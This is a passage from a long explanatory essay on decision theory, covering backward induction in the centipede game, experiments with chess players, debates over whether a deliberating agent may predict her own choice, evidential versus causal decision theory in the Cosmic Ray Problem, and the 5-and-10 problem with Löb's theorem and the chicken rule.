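| Bob stops at move 2 | $1 | $1 |
| Ann stops at move 3 | $0 | $0 |
| Nobody stops | $3 | $3 |

Everyone does best if nobody stops, and backward induction leads the players to that outcome. But suppose Ann is going to stop at once, although she would pass if she reached move 3. Bob knows this, and he would stop at move 2.

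Aumann considers Bob's plan irrational because Bob knows that Ann would pass at move 3, so he would get $3 by passing but only $1 by stopping. The players in this story therefore don't have common knowledge of rationality, so the story is not a counterexample to Aumann's theorem.

Stalnaker judges the plan by what Bob would believe if he had to make move 2. That could happen only if Ann had passed when he was sure she would stop. Having been wrong about her once, he might suspect that she would stop at move 3 and leave him with nothing, so it would be reasonable for him to take his $1. Ann knows he would do this, so she is right to take $2 at the start. Each player therefore gets $1 less than they could have had, even though both are rational and both know it.

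In this story, Bob would treat Ann's better move as a sign that something was wrong with her. Ann foresees his suspicion, so she never makes the move, and he never finds out that she would have passed again. Eve is in a similar position with the $100, except that she suspects herself.

Under the definition in Pacuit and Roy's slides, a choice is rational unless the player is certain that another would have paid more, so Bob can rationally stop if he has the slightest doubt that Ann will continue at move 3. If he maximises his average winnings instead, he should stop only if he thinks the chance that Ann will stop at move 3 is above two thirds. That is a lot to conclude from one surprising move, especially one that was in both players' interests.

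### Halpern's diagnosis

Halpern traced the disagreement to the sentence "if the player were to reach this node". His model includes a function that picks, for any situation and any node, the closest situation in which play reaches that node. This is much like Lewis's search for the most similar world in which Nixon presses the button. The function meets three conditions:

- In the situation it picks, play does reach the node.
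- If play reaches the node in the actual situation, it picks the actual situation.
- From the node onwards, the players' plans are the same as in the actual situation.

The third condition keeps Ann's later conduct fixed. She would pass at move 3 in the actual situation, so she would still pass there if she had surprised Bob at move 1. But none of these conditions fixes Bob's beliefs about her. Stalnaker's counterexample relies on this. In the closest situation in which Bob has to move, he can think that Ann might stop at move 3, though in fact she wouldn't.

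Halpern then adds a fourth condition, which is that Bob must already consider possible, in the actual situation, any course of later play he would consider possible on reaching move 2. Stalnaker's Bob breaks this condition because he is certain at the start that Ann would pass at move 3, but would lose that certainty if she surprised him. Under all four conditions, common knowledge of rationality again implies backward induction. Pacuit and Roy describe Aumann's theorem as a special case of Halpern's in which the players' beliefs are fixed.

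The theorems therefore don't conflict. No further proof could settle whether Bob ought to become suspicious, because that depends on what he knows about people like Ann. Stalnaker (1996) suggests why Bob needn't treat her moves as unrelated, in a footnote to *Knowledge, Belief and Counterfactual Reasoning in Games*. When players choose independently, one player's choice can't influence another's, but a third person may still treat the first choice as evidence about the second. Two moves by the same person are even more likely to have a common cause, such as a taste for risk or a poor grasp of the rules. Bob can therefore treat Ann's first pass as evidence about whether she'll pass again, even if the first pass doesn't cause another.

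Like the observer, Bob would be looking back at someone else's completed act. It would be odd to forbid him to change his mind about Ann just because he had been certain about her before.

Ann's own position is different, because Bob's suspicion would be an effect of her passing. If she follows CDT, she has to count that effect, even though she knows nothing is wrong with her. Similarly, if a doctor watching the fork sent everyone who turned right to hospital, a healthy woman would have a good causal reason to go left. If she turned right, she would lose time and money because the doctor inferred that she was ill, even though she had no reason to infer this herself.

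### Knowledge that allows no surprises

Aumann could answer that his theorem is about knowledge. Someone who knows what Ann will do can't turn out to be wrong, so he never has to revise his opinion. In another footnote, Stalnaker observes that models of this kind leave no room for revising beliefs, because nobody in them has a belief that could need revising. This protects the theorem, but it also means Bob can't use the theorem when Ann does surprise him.

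In *On the Centipede Game*, Aumann (1998) reports a common objection to backward induction. The argument relies on what the players would do if Ann passed, but if she passed, common knowledge of rationality would have failed and the argument would lose its basis. Aumann thinks this objection is unsound, and he also offers a proof for the centipede game that avoids the issue by assuming only that players choose rationally at nodes that play actually reaches.

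The proof works forwards to the last node that play could reach. Suppose the players have common knowledge of rationality, and move 3 is the latest move that play could reach. Then Bob knows at move 2 that if he passes, Ann will stop and leave him with $4. Stopping would give him $8, so a rational Bob stops, and play can't reach move 3. The same reasoning rules out every move after the first, so Ann must stop immediately.

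This proof doesn't require anyone to imagine how a player would behave after an impossible move. But it applies specifically to the centipede game, and Aumann notes that rationality at the nodes reached during play doesn't lead to backward induction in every game. The proof also covers only what happens while common knowledge holds. If Bob finds himself at move 2, he can conclude from the proof that common knowledge didn't hold, but he still has to predict whether Ann will pass again.

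Later work makes the assumptions behind his expectation more explicit. Balkenborg and Winter (1997), in *A necessary and sufficient epistemic condition for playing backward induction*, show that backward induction requires players to know only that everyone will be rational at later nodes. Bob may think Ann's first pass was foolish, provided he still knows she will choose well at move 3. *Heterogeneously Perceived Incentives in Dynamic Environments* (2021) describes a similar idea, in which players keep believing that the rest of the game will be played rationally, even after irrational moves. Selten's trembles would justify this belief, as would any other reason to think that a person's past mistakes don't predict future ones.

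In a different approach, Bob keeps believing that Ann is rational for as long as her behaviour is consistent with this. He then looks for a sensible reason for her pass, and the most natural one is that she hoped he would pass too. If so, she will stop at move 3, so he stops at move 2. Pacuit and Roy call this the dominant view of what leads to backward induction. It has the advantage of taking Ann's move seriously as evidence, but it requires Bob to prefer even a far-fetched rational explanation to one based on a common human failing.

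Aumann later narrowed his claim. According to *King of the Hill* (2016), he and Itai Arieli argued in 2015 that backward induction reasoning applies only to simple games, meaning games where each player moves just once. In such games, a player who deviates has no later move to predict.

Bob could also respond to a surprise more cautiously. He may not know how common trembles, traits and plans are, or have any sensible way to estimate it. *Uncertainty aversion and equilibrium in extensive games* uses theories of choice for people who dislike this kind of uncertainty. In the extreme case, Bob considers only the worst outcome. He could end up with $4 if he passes, so he takes the $8. Selten's Bob also takes the $8, but he is almost certain that Ann will stop at move 3, while this Bob has no idea what she will do.

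### What people do with the money in front of them

Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey ran the first well-known experiment on the game, reported in *An Experimental Study of the Centipede Game* (1992). Players took turns at a chance to claim the larger part of a growing pile of money, and met a series of different opponents. One version used the payoffs of the four-move game above, divided by ten. The first player took the money immediately in only 37 of the 662 games, and nobody ever took it in 23.

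McKelvey and Palfrey suggest that the players were unsure about one another's motives. If a selfish player thinks there is a small chance that her opponent is an altruist, she can do better by passing early and stopping later. EconPort, an economics teaching site, adds that some passes may be errors, because people are trying out strategies or have pressed the wrong key. The first explanation corresponds closely to lasting traits and the second to slips.

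Seventeen years later, Palacios-Huerta and Volij (2009), in *Field centipedes*, reported a very different result with highly ranked chess players, who are used to thinking several moves ahead. When they played one another, 69% of the first movers stopped immediately, and every Grandmaster did. In the laboratory, the researchers also varied who played whom. According to Futility Closet's popular summary, *The Centipede Game* (2013), students playing students ended only 3% of games in the first round. Palacios-Huerta and Volij found that games ended in the first round about ten times as often when students faced chess players. They concluded that play depends on a player's own rationality and what she thinks of her opponent's, rather than on altruism.

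Levitt, List and Sadoff (2009), in *Checkmate*, then repeated the field experiment as closely as they could. They recruited 206 players, including 26 Grandmasters, at two American chess tournaments. The players sat in separate rooms, didn't know whom they were facing, and sent their moves through experimenters at computers. The game had six moves, and 102 pairs played it.

| Move | Chooser gets by stopping | Chooser gets by passing, if nobody passes after that | Share who stopped |
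|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $4 | $2 | 3.9% |
| 2 | $8 | $4 | 10.2% |
| 3 | $16 | $8 | 19.3% |
| 4 | $32 | $16 | 35.2% |
| 5 | $64 | $32 | 58.7% |
| 6 | $128 | $64 | 63.2% |

None of the 16 Grandmasters who moved first stopped at move 1. In the earlier study, all 26 had done so.

Levitt and colleagues also tested whether the players could reason backwards at all by having them play a race to 100. Two players take turns adding a number from 1 to 9 to a running total, and whoever reaches 100 wins $10. The second player can always win by bringing the total to 10, 20, 30 and so on. In 57% of the pairs, a player found this solution at the first opportunity and kept to it. In another version, players could add any number from 1 to 10, so the winning totals were 1, 12, 23 and so on. Only 13% of pairs solved that version on the first move.

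Fifteen players made no mistakes in either race. Ten of them moved first in the centipede game, and all ten passed at move 1. Over the whole game, the fifteen stopped at only 17% of their opportunities, and players who had shown no skill in the races stopped about as often. So an inability to reason backwards can't explain most of the passing.

The two chess studies remain hard to reconcile. The races probably didn't put people in a cooperative mood, because only 1.9% of pairs who played the centipede game first stopped at move 1. Levitt and colleagues point out that tournament players often cooperate, for instance by agreeing to a draw or splitting prize money. That may help explain their own results, but the earlier study also used chess players, and most of them stopped.

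### Slips or types?

Passing was the norm in these experiments, so it hardly counts as a deviation from habit. In Levitt and colleagues' games, 98 of the 102 first movers passed. A pass at move 1 therefore reveals little about the player. Even if 30% of first movers always passed, seeing one pass would raise the probability that this player always passes from 30% to only about 31%.

Passing also made financial sense. First movers who passed at move 1 earned $44.85 on average, compared with the $4 they could have had by stopping. At move 5, passing returned about $115 on average, because 7 of the 19 players who reached move 6 passed there too. A player could therefore pass at move 5 without being confused or generous, as long as she had a fair idea of what her opponents were like. Levitt and colleagues also cite Philip Reny's point that common belief in rationality can't continue after a first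 pass, which means the pass itself could be rational.

Move 6 is more informative, because nobody moves after it. A player who passes there gives up $64 for certain, and can see this without reasoning backward. If the 7 passes were slips, players at move 6 slipped 37% of the time, so slips were far from rare. Two of the fifteen players with perfect records in the races reached move 6, and both passed. One Grandmaster who reached the last move explained that he would have stopped against an enemy, but that "this man is my friend." Players like him had a reason to pass, which would probably lead them to pass again.

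Errors may still explain some of the pattern. The share of players who stopped rose steadily as the sums grew, as we would expect if people take more care when a mistake costs more. Errors with the same small probability at every node wouldn't produce this rise. But the rise also fits selfish players who imitate generous ones early on and take the money later. The students' behaviour in the laboratory favours this kind of explanation over slips, since players who make slips have no reason to make fewer of them against a chess player.

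Players also change how they play as they gain experience. In *On Replication and Perturbation of the McKelvey and Palfrey Centipede Game Experiment* (2015), people played ten rounds of each version of the game against anonymous opponents, and moved towards immediate stopping somewhat faster than in the original experiment. Some players who passed in the early rounds must have been acting on a guess about their opponents that they later gave up, so a single pass from them would have been a poor guide to what they did by the tenth round.

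## Whether a deliberating agent may use its own habit as evidence

Bob only has to predict Ann's next move, but an agent who consults her own record is trying to predict a move she also has to make. Like anyone else, Ann can infer from her record that she will almost certainly take the $1, but she hasn't chosen yet. Some philosophers think that nobody can reasonably predict a choice while making it. If they are right, Eve's reasoning fails at its first step, because her fear of the $100 starts from a prediction of her own conduct.

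### The case against predicting one's own choice

The philosopher Isaac Levi coined the slogan for this view, "deliberation crowds out prediction", and Wolfgang Spohn argued for it as early as 1977. Neither objects to predicting what someone else will do. Levi also allows a person to predict her own later choices, so Eve could forecast at breakfast which banknote she will take at noon, but at noon she would have to drop the forecast.

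Rabinowicz, in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* (2002), distinguishes two versions of the view. According to the weak thesis, a person who is choosing doesn't give any of her options a probability of 0 or 1, so Eve couldn't be certain that she will take the $1. According to the strong thesis, which Spohn and Levi both defend, she gives them no probabilities at all. Eve then couldn't assign a value to q, the probability that she decides on the $100, and her whole calculation depends on q.

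Part of the view's appeal comes from ideas about freedom. In an argument that Jennie Louise described in 2009, without endorsing it, someone who deliberates treats herself as able to act on reasons, while someone who predicts her own act seems to treat herself as an object controlled by causes, and she can't consistently do both. Hájek, in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* (2016), replies that onlookers would then deny her agency whenever they predicted what she would do, and nobody thinks they do. Even Kant, whose two ways of viewing an action lie behind the argument, didn't think prediction excludes freedom. In a passage Rabinowicz quotes, Kant says we could still call a man free even if we could predict his conduct as surely as an eclipse.

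Spohn and Levi rely more on bets, because a common way to measure how strongly someone believes something is to see what she would stake on it. Suppose a woman prefers red wine with her dinner but would switch to white for anything over $4. Someone offers her a bet that costs $10 and pays $15 if she drinks white. She accepts, because she can drink white and gain $5. If the bet costs $4 and pays $6, she declines, because she would gain only $2. Both bets cost two thirds of the prize, so someone betting on a belief would accept both or decline both. Spohn concludes that her choices about the bets don't reflect any probability.

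Levi imagines an agent who prefers red wine to white and is choosing between them. If she is offered a bet that pays $10 when she drinks red, she should be willing to pay any price up to $10 for it, because she can order the red and get her money back. If that price measures her belief, she is certain that she will drink red. But Levi also holds that an act is an option only as long as the agent hasn't ruled it out, so white is no longer an option. A rational person might choose any option she has left, so she can't use the theory of rational choice to reject any of them. To avoid this result, Levi wants her to assign no probabilities to her options. In *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* (2007), Levi grants that she could assign them without contradicting herself, but thinks they would be useless to her.

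Spohn had given a simpler argument for the same conclusion. A person chooses the act she likes best, however probable it is, so its probability is irrelevant to her choice.

### What the bets fail to show

Rabinowicz accepts that bets can't measure a person's beliefs about her present options, but he blames the method of measurement. A bet on her own act gives her a new reason to perform it, and so changes the probability it was meant to measure. In Hájek's example, he is very confident that he will fall asleep tonight, but if he stood to win $1 million by falling asleep, he would still be awake at 5 a.m. That doesn't mean he had no confidence before the bet.

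Hájek also denies that people must be certain they will choose rationally, or that being certain they won't do something makes them unable to do it. A diner at his imaginary restaurant may be sure she won't order the shot of petrol on the menu and still be able to order it. Similarly, Eve is nearly sure she won't take the $100, but nothing stops her from taking it.

In his view, a person usually has better evidence about her own choice than onlookers do, because she knows what she did before and can notice which way she is leaning. He draws here on James Joyce, who criticised Levi's thesis in 2002 and held that a person's awareness of her own will overrides the evidence available to everyone else.

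Rabinowicz thinks these probabilities have a modest use in showing a person which options deserve serious thought. He also asks Spohn to show that they do harm, since otherwise there is no reason to discard at noon a forecast that was well supported at breakfast. Eve's case does not show that the probabilities themselves do harm. Her forecast costs her $99 only because of how EDT uses it, and a follower of CDT could make the same forecast and still take the $100.

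Banning the forecast wouldn't lead Eve to the $100 either. EDT may seem to need only the probability of a ray given each banknote, and Rabinowicz agrees that someone could have conditional probabilities like these without having a probability for the act itself. But he points out that the missing figure can sometimes be worked out from the others. Applied to the ray, his formula is:

P(takes $100) = [P(ray) − P(ray | takes $1)] / [P(ray | takes $100) − P(ray | takes $1)]

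If only a ray can make Eve take the $100, this comes to (0.000001 − 0) / (1 − 0), or one in a million, so she does have a probability for her act. Since the story fixes how common rays are, she could obey the strong thesis only by giving up the two conditional probabilities that EDT uses. Without them, she can say only that taking the $100 is worth between −$900 and $100.

### Having the evidence and setting it aside

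A person might have a prediction of her own choice and still be right to ignore it when deciding. Vavova describes the view Hájek attacks as one about whether people may take such evidence into account, and argues in *Deliberation and Prediction* (2016) that he overlooks the view's most plausible version.

*Prediction and Decision* (2026) uses an example to distinguish forecasting from deciding. You volunteer for a psychology experiment in which neuroscientists control your thoughts through a chip in your brain, and they promise not to make you do anything out of character. They tell you they will send you for a walk at lunchtime. You believe them, so you predict that you will go, though you haven't decided to. If you had decided to go, you would also believe that you will, but you would base that belief on your reasons for walking instead of on evidence that you will walk.

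Joyce rejects Levi's ban on self-prediction, but his Evidential Autonomy Thesis holds that a deliberating agent may ignore any evidence about what she is likely to do. In *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*, Liu and Price (2019) argue that Joyce and Levi disagree mainly about words, because Joyce counts as a kind of belief what Levi would call an intention. They compare a person's view of her own choice with her view of her own beliefs. If someone asks whether you believe it is raining, you look at the weather rather than examine your mind. Similarly, someone deciding what to order looks at the menu instead of checking last month's receipts to see what she usually orders.

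In *Are Newcomb problems really decisions?*, Joyce (2007) argues that an agent may ignore good evidence about what she will do, because her beliefs about what she is about to do are closely tied to the immediate causes of her doing it, so she can create evidence that outweighs earlier correlations. A woman who has just decided to take the $100 knows something that isn't in her record, so for her q is close to 1. A ray could explain her taking the $100 only if she had in fact decided on the $1, so the chance that a ray explains it is far below one in a million.

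This shows that Eve isn't bound by her past, but not which option she should take. If she decides to take the $1, her decision is also new evidence, and it confirms that taking the $100 would be a bad sign. Either choice is therefore rational under EDT once she has settled on it. Joyce avoids this difficulty because he defends CDT, on which she should take the $100 whatever she expects of herself.

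In the last chapter of *Evidence, Decision and Causality* (2014), Arif Ahmed considers a stricter rule, that a deliberating agent should treat her act as no evidence about the past. This rule would solve Eve's problem, since she would then consider a ray equally likely whichever note she took. It would also mean that EDT recommends taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

In *A dutch book against CDT?*, Schwarz discusses the best argument Ahmed finds for the rule, which both philosophers reject. A gambling addict knows that she has often given in to temptation. This is evidence that she will gamble tonight, but it gives her no reason to gamble. If "What will I do?" and "What should I do?" are the same question for someone deliberating, her history is irrelevant to both. Ahmed replies that "I will gamble" can express either a prediction or an intention, and that only the intention should be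 unaffected by her history. Schwarz isn't sure about this reply, but he thinks the argument fails anyway, because someone who doubts her own rationality may well expect to do one thing while believing she ought to do another.

*Self Prediction in Practical Reasoning* (2020) opposes a complete ban on using self-predictions, but argues that the standards that would guide a fully rational and strong-willed person still carry some weight for the rest of us. On this view, the gambler might sensibly leave her bank card at home, without concluding that gambling is all right because she was going to do it anyway.

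Eve's record is harder to disregard than the gambler's. The gambler's history is evidence only of her own weakness, whereas Eve's changes what taking the $100 would indicate about her brain. Eve can agree that her habit gives her no reason to take the $1 and still think that a probable trip to hospital is a reason to take it.

### When the act has probability zero

Yudkowsky and Soares write that "EDT agents condition, they don't counterfact". If Eve is certain that she will take the $1, the probability that she takes the $100 is zero, and the usual formula gives no conditional expectation for taking it.

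Eve can give an act probability zero without ruling it out. In Levi's example, someone tosses a fair coin forever. The share of heads settles at one half with probability 1, but other outcomes are still possible. Levi's own weak thesis therefore requires only that each option remain a serious possibility, even if its probability is zero. The $100 could remain open to Eve even though she has no way to value it.

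Hájek would change how Eve values taking the $100. He thinks conditional probability should be a basic notion instead of a ratio of two other probabilities. For instance, the probability of an event given itself should be 1, even if the event has no probability of its own. Eve could then be certain of taking the $1 and still have a view about what taking the $100 would indicate.

But she would need some way to arrive at that view. Suppose we make both p, the chance of a ray, and q, the chance of deciding on the $100, smaller and smaller. Where they end up doesn't settle the value of the $100, because what matters is their ratio on the way:

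| As both chances shrink towards zero | Share of $100s that involve a ray | Value of the $100 |
|---|---|---|
| q is always zero | 100% | −$900 |
| q is always 9 times p | 10% | $0 |
| q is always 99 times p | 1% | $90 |
| p is always zero | 0% | $100 |

The usual answer, that a stray cosmic ray could always strike, amounts to the top row. It makes the expectation defined but gives the $100 the lowest of these values. If the story had mentioned a sneeze that sends Eve's hand to the wrong note and does no other harm, she would have valued the $100 at $100 and taken it. So the act's expectation here depends almost entirely on which mishap we add to the story.

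### Jeffrey's test for decisions

Richard Jeffrey, who developed the standard form of EDT, added a test to it in 1983. An agent supposes she has made a final decision to perform an act, and asks whether she would still rather perform that act than any other. If so, the decision is ratifiable. The test requires some chance that she decides on one act and performs another. Without that chance, she would again be conditioning on an event with probability zero.

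Jeffrey's test helps in the case where a lesion leads to both smoking and cancer. A woman who supposes that she has decided to smoke has already treated that decision as evidence that she has the lesion. If only a missing lighter might now stop her, failing to smoke wouldn't be a sign of better health, so she would prefer to smoke. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that an agent following this version of EDT would smoke.

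In the Cosmic Ray Problem, however, what separates the decision from the act is the ray itself:

| | Takes the $1 | Takes the $100 |
|---|---|---|
| Has decided on the $1 | $1 | −$900 |
| Has decided on the $100 | −$999 | $100 |

If Eve has decided to take the $1, taking it is better by $901, and if she has decided to take the $100, taking that is better by $1,099. Both decisions are therefore ratifiable, so the ratifiability test rules out neither and Eve is left with her habit.

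Harmless slips would change this result. Suppose a sneeze moves Eve's hand to the other note s times as often as a ray does. If she decided on the $1 but took the $100, the probability that a ray was responsible would be 1/(1 + s). When s is above about 9.1, taking the $100 has a higher expected value than taking the $1, so the decision to take the $1 fails Jeffrey's test. But Eve's habit already makes her almost certain that she will decide on the $1, so supposing that she has decided on it adds almost no information. If harmless slips were that common, ordinary EDT would also recommend the $100, and she wouldn't need Jeffrey's test.

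Most of the literature on ratifiability is concerned with cases that have too few ratifiable acts. In *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory*, Joyce (2009) discusses such a case from Andy Egan. You can shoot at a king. Hitting him would bring about a golden age, worth 10, missing would bring you a punishment worth −10, and refraining is worth 0. Some people have a brain lesion that gives many of them the nerve to shoot but also makes their hands shake, so they would miss. If you decide to shoot, you are 75% likely to have the lesion, so shooting is worth −5 and you would rather refrain. If you decide to refrain, you are only 12.5% likely to have it, so shooting would be worth 7.5 and you would rather shoot. Neither decision is ratifiable, whereas Eve has the opposite problem because both of her decisions are.

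Joyce uses a causal form of the test, in which the agent supposes that she has decided and then compares the acts by what they would cause. Eve's decision to take the $1 fails this test, much as it failed Pruss's. But this correct result comes from CDT, which recommends taking the $100 even without a test.

An evidentialist could instead add a rule for choosing between ratifiable decisions. Schwarz, writing about CDT, favours choosing the best of the stable states when there are several. For Eve, the best one is the decision for the $100, worth about $100 rather than $1. To use this rule, however, she has to compare her two possible decisions instead of comparing the two notes given a decision she has already made.

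### Eells and the tickle

Ellery Eells defended EDT in 1984 by assuming that the agent knows more about herself. The textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* explains his idea with a gene that causes cancer and also causes smoking, by making people want to smoke. A woman who feels the desire already has evidence of the gene. Smoking gives her no further evidence, because among people with the same desire, smokers are no more likely to have the gene than non-smokers. EDT therefore permits her to smoke. Philosophers call this the tickle defence, after the noticeable "tickle" of desire.

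A cosmic ray that strikes after Eve has decided produces no tickle, because her wishes and intentions are the same as on any other day. Among people who feel exactly as she does, those who end up with the $100 are those struck by rays. More self-knowledge can even make things worse. If Eve is a little unsure of herself, she may think there is one chance in 10,000 that she will decide on the $100, and so value taking it at $90. If she then looks inward and finds a settled intention to take the $1, that chance disappears and the value of taking the $100 drops to −$900.

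The tickle defence works only if the victim can notice the ray's damage before she chooses. It would work against a different ray, one that always gave its victim a sudden craving for large banknotes before the choice. If Eve felt the craving, she would know that she had to go to hospital whichever note she took, so she would take the $100. If she felt no craving, she would know that no ray had struck her, and she would still take the $100.

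Eells also argued that as an agent becomes aware of which way she is leaning, an act's value as news moves towards its value as a cause. Rabinowicz describes this argument and mentions that Howard Sobel has criticised it. In Eve's case, Eells's claim holds at most for the note she is about to take. As she becomes surer that she will take the $1, the value of the $100 as news falls towards −$900, although taking it would still make her $99 richer than taking the $1.

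### Deciding on a note and taking it

Eve might do better to treat her decisions, rather than the acts that follow them, as her options. A ray that strikes after she decides is equally likely whichever option she picks, so each decision has the same expected value under EDT as under FDT, and Eve chooses the $100 if she follows EDT.

She doesn't need q for this calculation, so even someone who accepts the strong thesis can use it. The philosopher Frank Ramsey, whom Liu and Price quote, thought it evidently possible to have a degree of belief in a result given an act without having a definite degree of belief in the act. The formula that revealed the probability of taking the $100 reveals nothing here, because a ray has the same probability given either decision, which makes both the numerator and the denominator zero.

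Levi has a further reason to prefer this reading, since he holds that something is an option only if the agent is certain to carry it out once she chooses it. Eve can't be certain that she will take the note she chooses, so taking it isn't strictly an option for her. Levi's condition is very demanding, since hardly anyone would ever have the option of picking up a banknote if it were right. But it fits the ordinary thought that people deliberate to settle what they can, and Eve can't settle where a ray will send her hand.

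Yudkowsky and Soares let FDT use decisions, so it would be fair to let EDT use them too. Some of the difference between Eve and Fiona in this problem therefore comes from how their options are described rather than from their theories.

The proposal fails if Eve is certain that she will decide on the $1. The probability that she decides on the $100 is then zero, and a ray that only moves her hand can't raise it, so the expectation given that decision is undefined. If she has even a tiny chance of deciding on the $100 in the ordinary way, the expectation is defined and close to $100. But if the ray strikes earlier and changes the decision itself, her old calculation applies to the decision instead of the action. She will then decide on the $100 only if ordinary decisions for it are more than about nine times as common as those caused by a ray.

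The evidentialist could retreat again and say that the agent's real option is to lean towards the $100 or to start thinking about it, but a ray could cause those too. At some point she has to say that a mental event produced by a ray isn't the agent's own doing and so isn't one of the agent's options. This is reasonable, but it relies on a view about which causes leave a decision up to the agent, and people often prefer EDT because it promises to avoid causal notions.

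Yudkowsky and Soares state that ratification and the tickle defence don't help EDT in problems like the Cosmic Ray Problem. The calculations for the ray support both claims, but Yudkowsky and Soares give their reasons only for the termite letter, where Eve pays even if she has perfect self-knowledge and even if she already knows that she will pay. Treating decisions as the options in the Cosmic Ray Problem, which they don't discuss, does get Eve the $100 if the ray strikes after she has decided.

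It doesn't help Eve with the letter. Nothing stops her from paying once she has decided to, and the predictor anticipates both the decision and the payment. For someone who has received the letter, deciding to pay is as good a sign that the house has no termites as paying is, so Eve still pays the $1,000.

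## Whether the inference to damage is circular

A chess player sees that she can leave her queen open to capture and then force checkmate in four moves. But she thinks that only poor players put their queens in danger, and that poor players make mistakes when they try a four-move mate. She concludes that if she made the move, she would probably go wrong afterwards and lose her queen for nothing, so she plays something else.

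In the discussion under his 2019 post *Troll Bridge*, Abram Demski gave the example of a player considering a move. He thinks she should work out where the move leads without assuming she would have to be insane to make it. If it turns out to lose, she can call it insane then. If she assumes insanity from the start, she may avoid the move only because it looks insane, when it looks insane only because she avoids it.

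### When a bad-looking move is a fair warning

A commenter called Gurkenglas objected that the player's inference is often sensible. A weak player with some evidence but no proof that a sacrifice works is right to remember that queen sacrifices usually fail. Skill also varies from day to day, so someone whose last few moves were foolish shouldn't rely on herself to carry out a difficult combination.

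Gurkenglas also described a player whose choices come from adding up the weighted scores of three subroutines. She doesn't know the weights. One subroutine favours moving big pieces, one favours good chess, and one favours winning. Moves A and B begin a promising gambit that the big-piece subroutine would later ruin, while move C is safe. The big-piece subroutine gives C full marks, B a fifth of full marks and A nothing. The good-chess subroutine gives A and B full marks.

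Suppose the third subroutine backs only A. Then A can beat C only if the two sensible subroutines together outweigh the clumsy one, which they must also do to finish the gambit. B can win with the clumsy subroutine's help, even when the other two are too weak to finish. So although A and B are equally good on the board, a player who finds herself choosing B has reason to worry that she won't finish the gambit.

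Demski conceded that expecting more bad moves after a bad-looking one makes perfect sense and isn't an example of the mistake he had in mind. The mistake arises when the only reason the move looks bad is that bad moves would follow it. He admitted that he had no natural chess position in which anyone would reason like that.

The player in the original example also seems to have made a simpler error. Suppose a club's records contain 100 games in which someone left a queen to be taken. In 90 it was an oversight, and in the other 10 the player had worked out a mate and nearly always went on to win. A spectator who sees only the move should expect the player to do badly. But the player knows that she has worked out a mate, so she should compare herself with the 10 who had done the same. Eve has no such group to compare herself with, because nobody with her habit has ever taken the $100 on purpose.

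In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) make the same distinction for an agent like Appel's, which almost always goes left but could go right if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. They write, "If this reasoning in itself is why you always go left, you've gone wrong."

We can test whether a habit rests on circular reasoning by asking what the agent would do if it didn't consider the rays. Appel's agent would still go left if nobody had told it about them, so its reasoning isn't circular. Eve's is, because she would take the $100 straight away if she stopped worrying about them.

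### Five dollars or ten

The 5-and-10 problem shows how a program can get into such a circle by logic alone. The example of Eve leaves room to doubt that any agent would do so unaided, because Yudkowsky and Soares had to stipulate her habit.

The program can take $5 or $10, and it wants as much money as possible. It knows its own source code and the rules of the problem. Demski and Garrabrant have it decide as follows:

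- Spend a long time looking for proofs of statements of the form "If I take the $5, I get x, and if I take the $10, I get y."
- If you find a proof in which x is greater than y, take the $5.
- Otherwise, take the $10.

If the program searches for long enough, it always takes the $5, even though nobody would expect a proof that the $5 is better.

In 1955 the logician Martin Löb published a theorem about formal systems such as Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. Suppose such a system can prove that if it had a proof of some statement, the statement would be true. Löb showed that the system can then prove the statement itself. This is surprising because "if I could prove it, it would be true" sounds like something a sensible reasoner would say about any statement, yet a consistent system can prove this only for statements that it can prove anyway.

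Now let P be the statement "If I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get $0."

1. Suppose there is a proof of P.
2. The program will find it and, since 5 is more than 0, take the $5.
3. The program then gets $5, so the first half of P is true.
4. The second half is true as well. In formal logic, an "if–then" statement counts as true whenever its "if" part is false, and the program doesn't take the $10.
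5. So a proof of P would make P true. The system can prove this much, and by Löb's theorem it can therefore prove P.

The program finds the proof that taking the $10 would yield nothing, so it takes the $5. But the proof holds because the program takes the $5. Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. Running the program for longer doesn't help, since the extra time only makes it more likely to find the proof.

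A program that looks for short proofs first will take the $10 in this simple case. But spurious proofs can be short too, and they don't get much longer as the world becomes harder to predict, whereas proofs of the acts' real consequences do. Doubt about the situation doesn't reliably prevent the problem either, because an agent that is 95% sure it faces the 5-and-10 problem can still run the whole argument on the assumption that it does.

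The usual theories of counterfactuals don't solve this problem. Lewis would add a small miracle before the act, and Dorr would change the distant past, but neither change affects what a given program computes, so the act that the program doesn't take is still logically impossible. Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, call suppositions about such acts counterpossibles and argue that decision theory needs an account of them.

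In the discussion of Demski and Garrabrant's *Decision Theory* (2018), a reader asked why any of this should be hard, given that people take the $10 without difficulty. Demski replied that people may have equally absurd beliefs about the act they don't take. Someone who knows she takes the $10 may think she would have to be blind to take the $5. That belief does her no harm, because she takes the $10 anyway. An agent that takes the $5 may have equally absurd beliefs about taking the $10 that stop it from finding out it chose badly.

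The same kind of mistake can be harmless in one agent and ruinous in another, depending on which habit the agent has. Neither agent gets feedback, because neither tries the other act. The agent with the bad habit can't detect its error by noticing that its beliefs about the other act are strange, since the agent with the good habit also has strange beliefs about the act it doesn't try.

Shmi, a commenter in that discussion, thought that an agent could avoid the trouble by examining its own algorithm, seeing that it takes the $10, and asking nothing further, because an agent that took the $5 would be a different agent. Vladimir Nesov, another commenter, asked what the agent should do if it saw that it takes the $5, since stopping there would leave it with the smaller sum. Nesov answered that the agent could take the $10 instead, making the prediction false.

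### Playing chicken

Decision theorists call Nesov's answer "playing chicken with the universe", or the chicken rule. Under this rule, if you ever prove that you won't do something, you do it immediately.

The rule blocks the spurious proof. The program can easily prove that taking the $10 brings $10. If it also had a proof of P, it could combine the two to prove that it doesn't take the $10. The rule would then make it take the $10 at once and get $10, so P would be false. Since a proof of P would no longer make P true, Löb's theorem can't be used to prove P.

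The program never has to carry out the threat as long as its logic is sound. If it proved that it wouldn't take the $10, it would take the $10, and its logic would have proved a falsehood. Benson-Tilsen, in *UDT with Known Search Order*, shows that for one class of simple agents, which live in a predictable universe and know the order in which they look for proofs, playing chicken is the only way to guarantee the best result.

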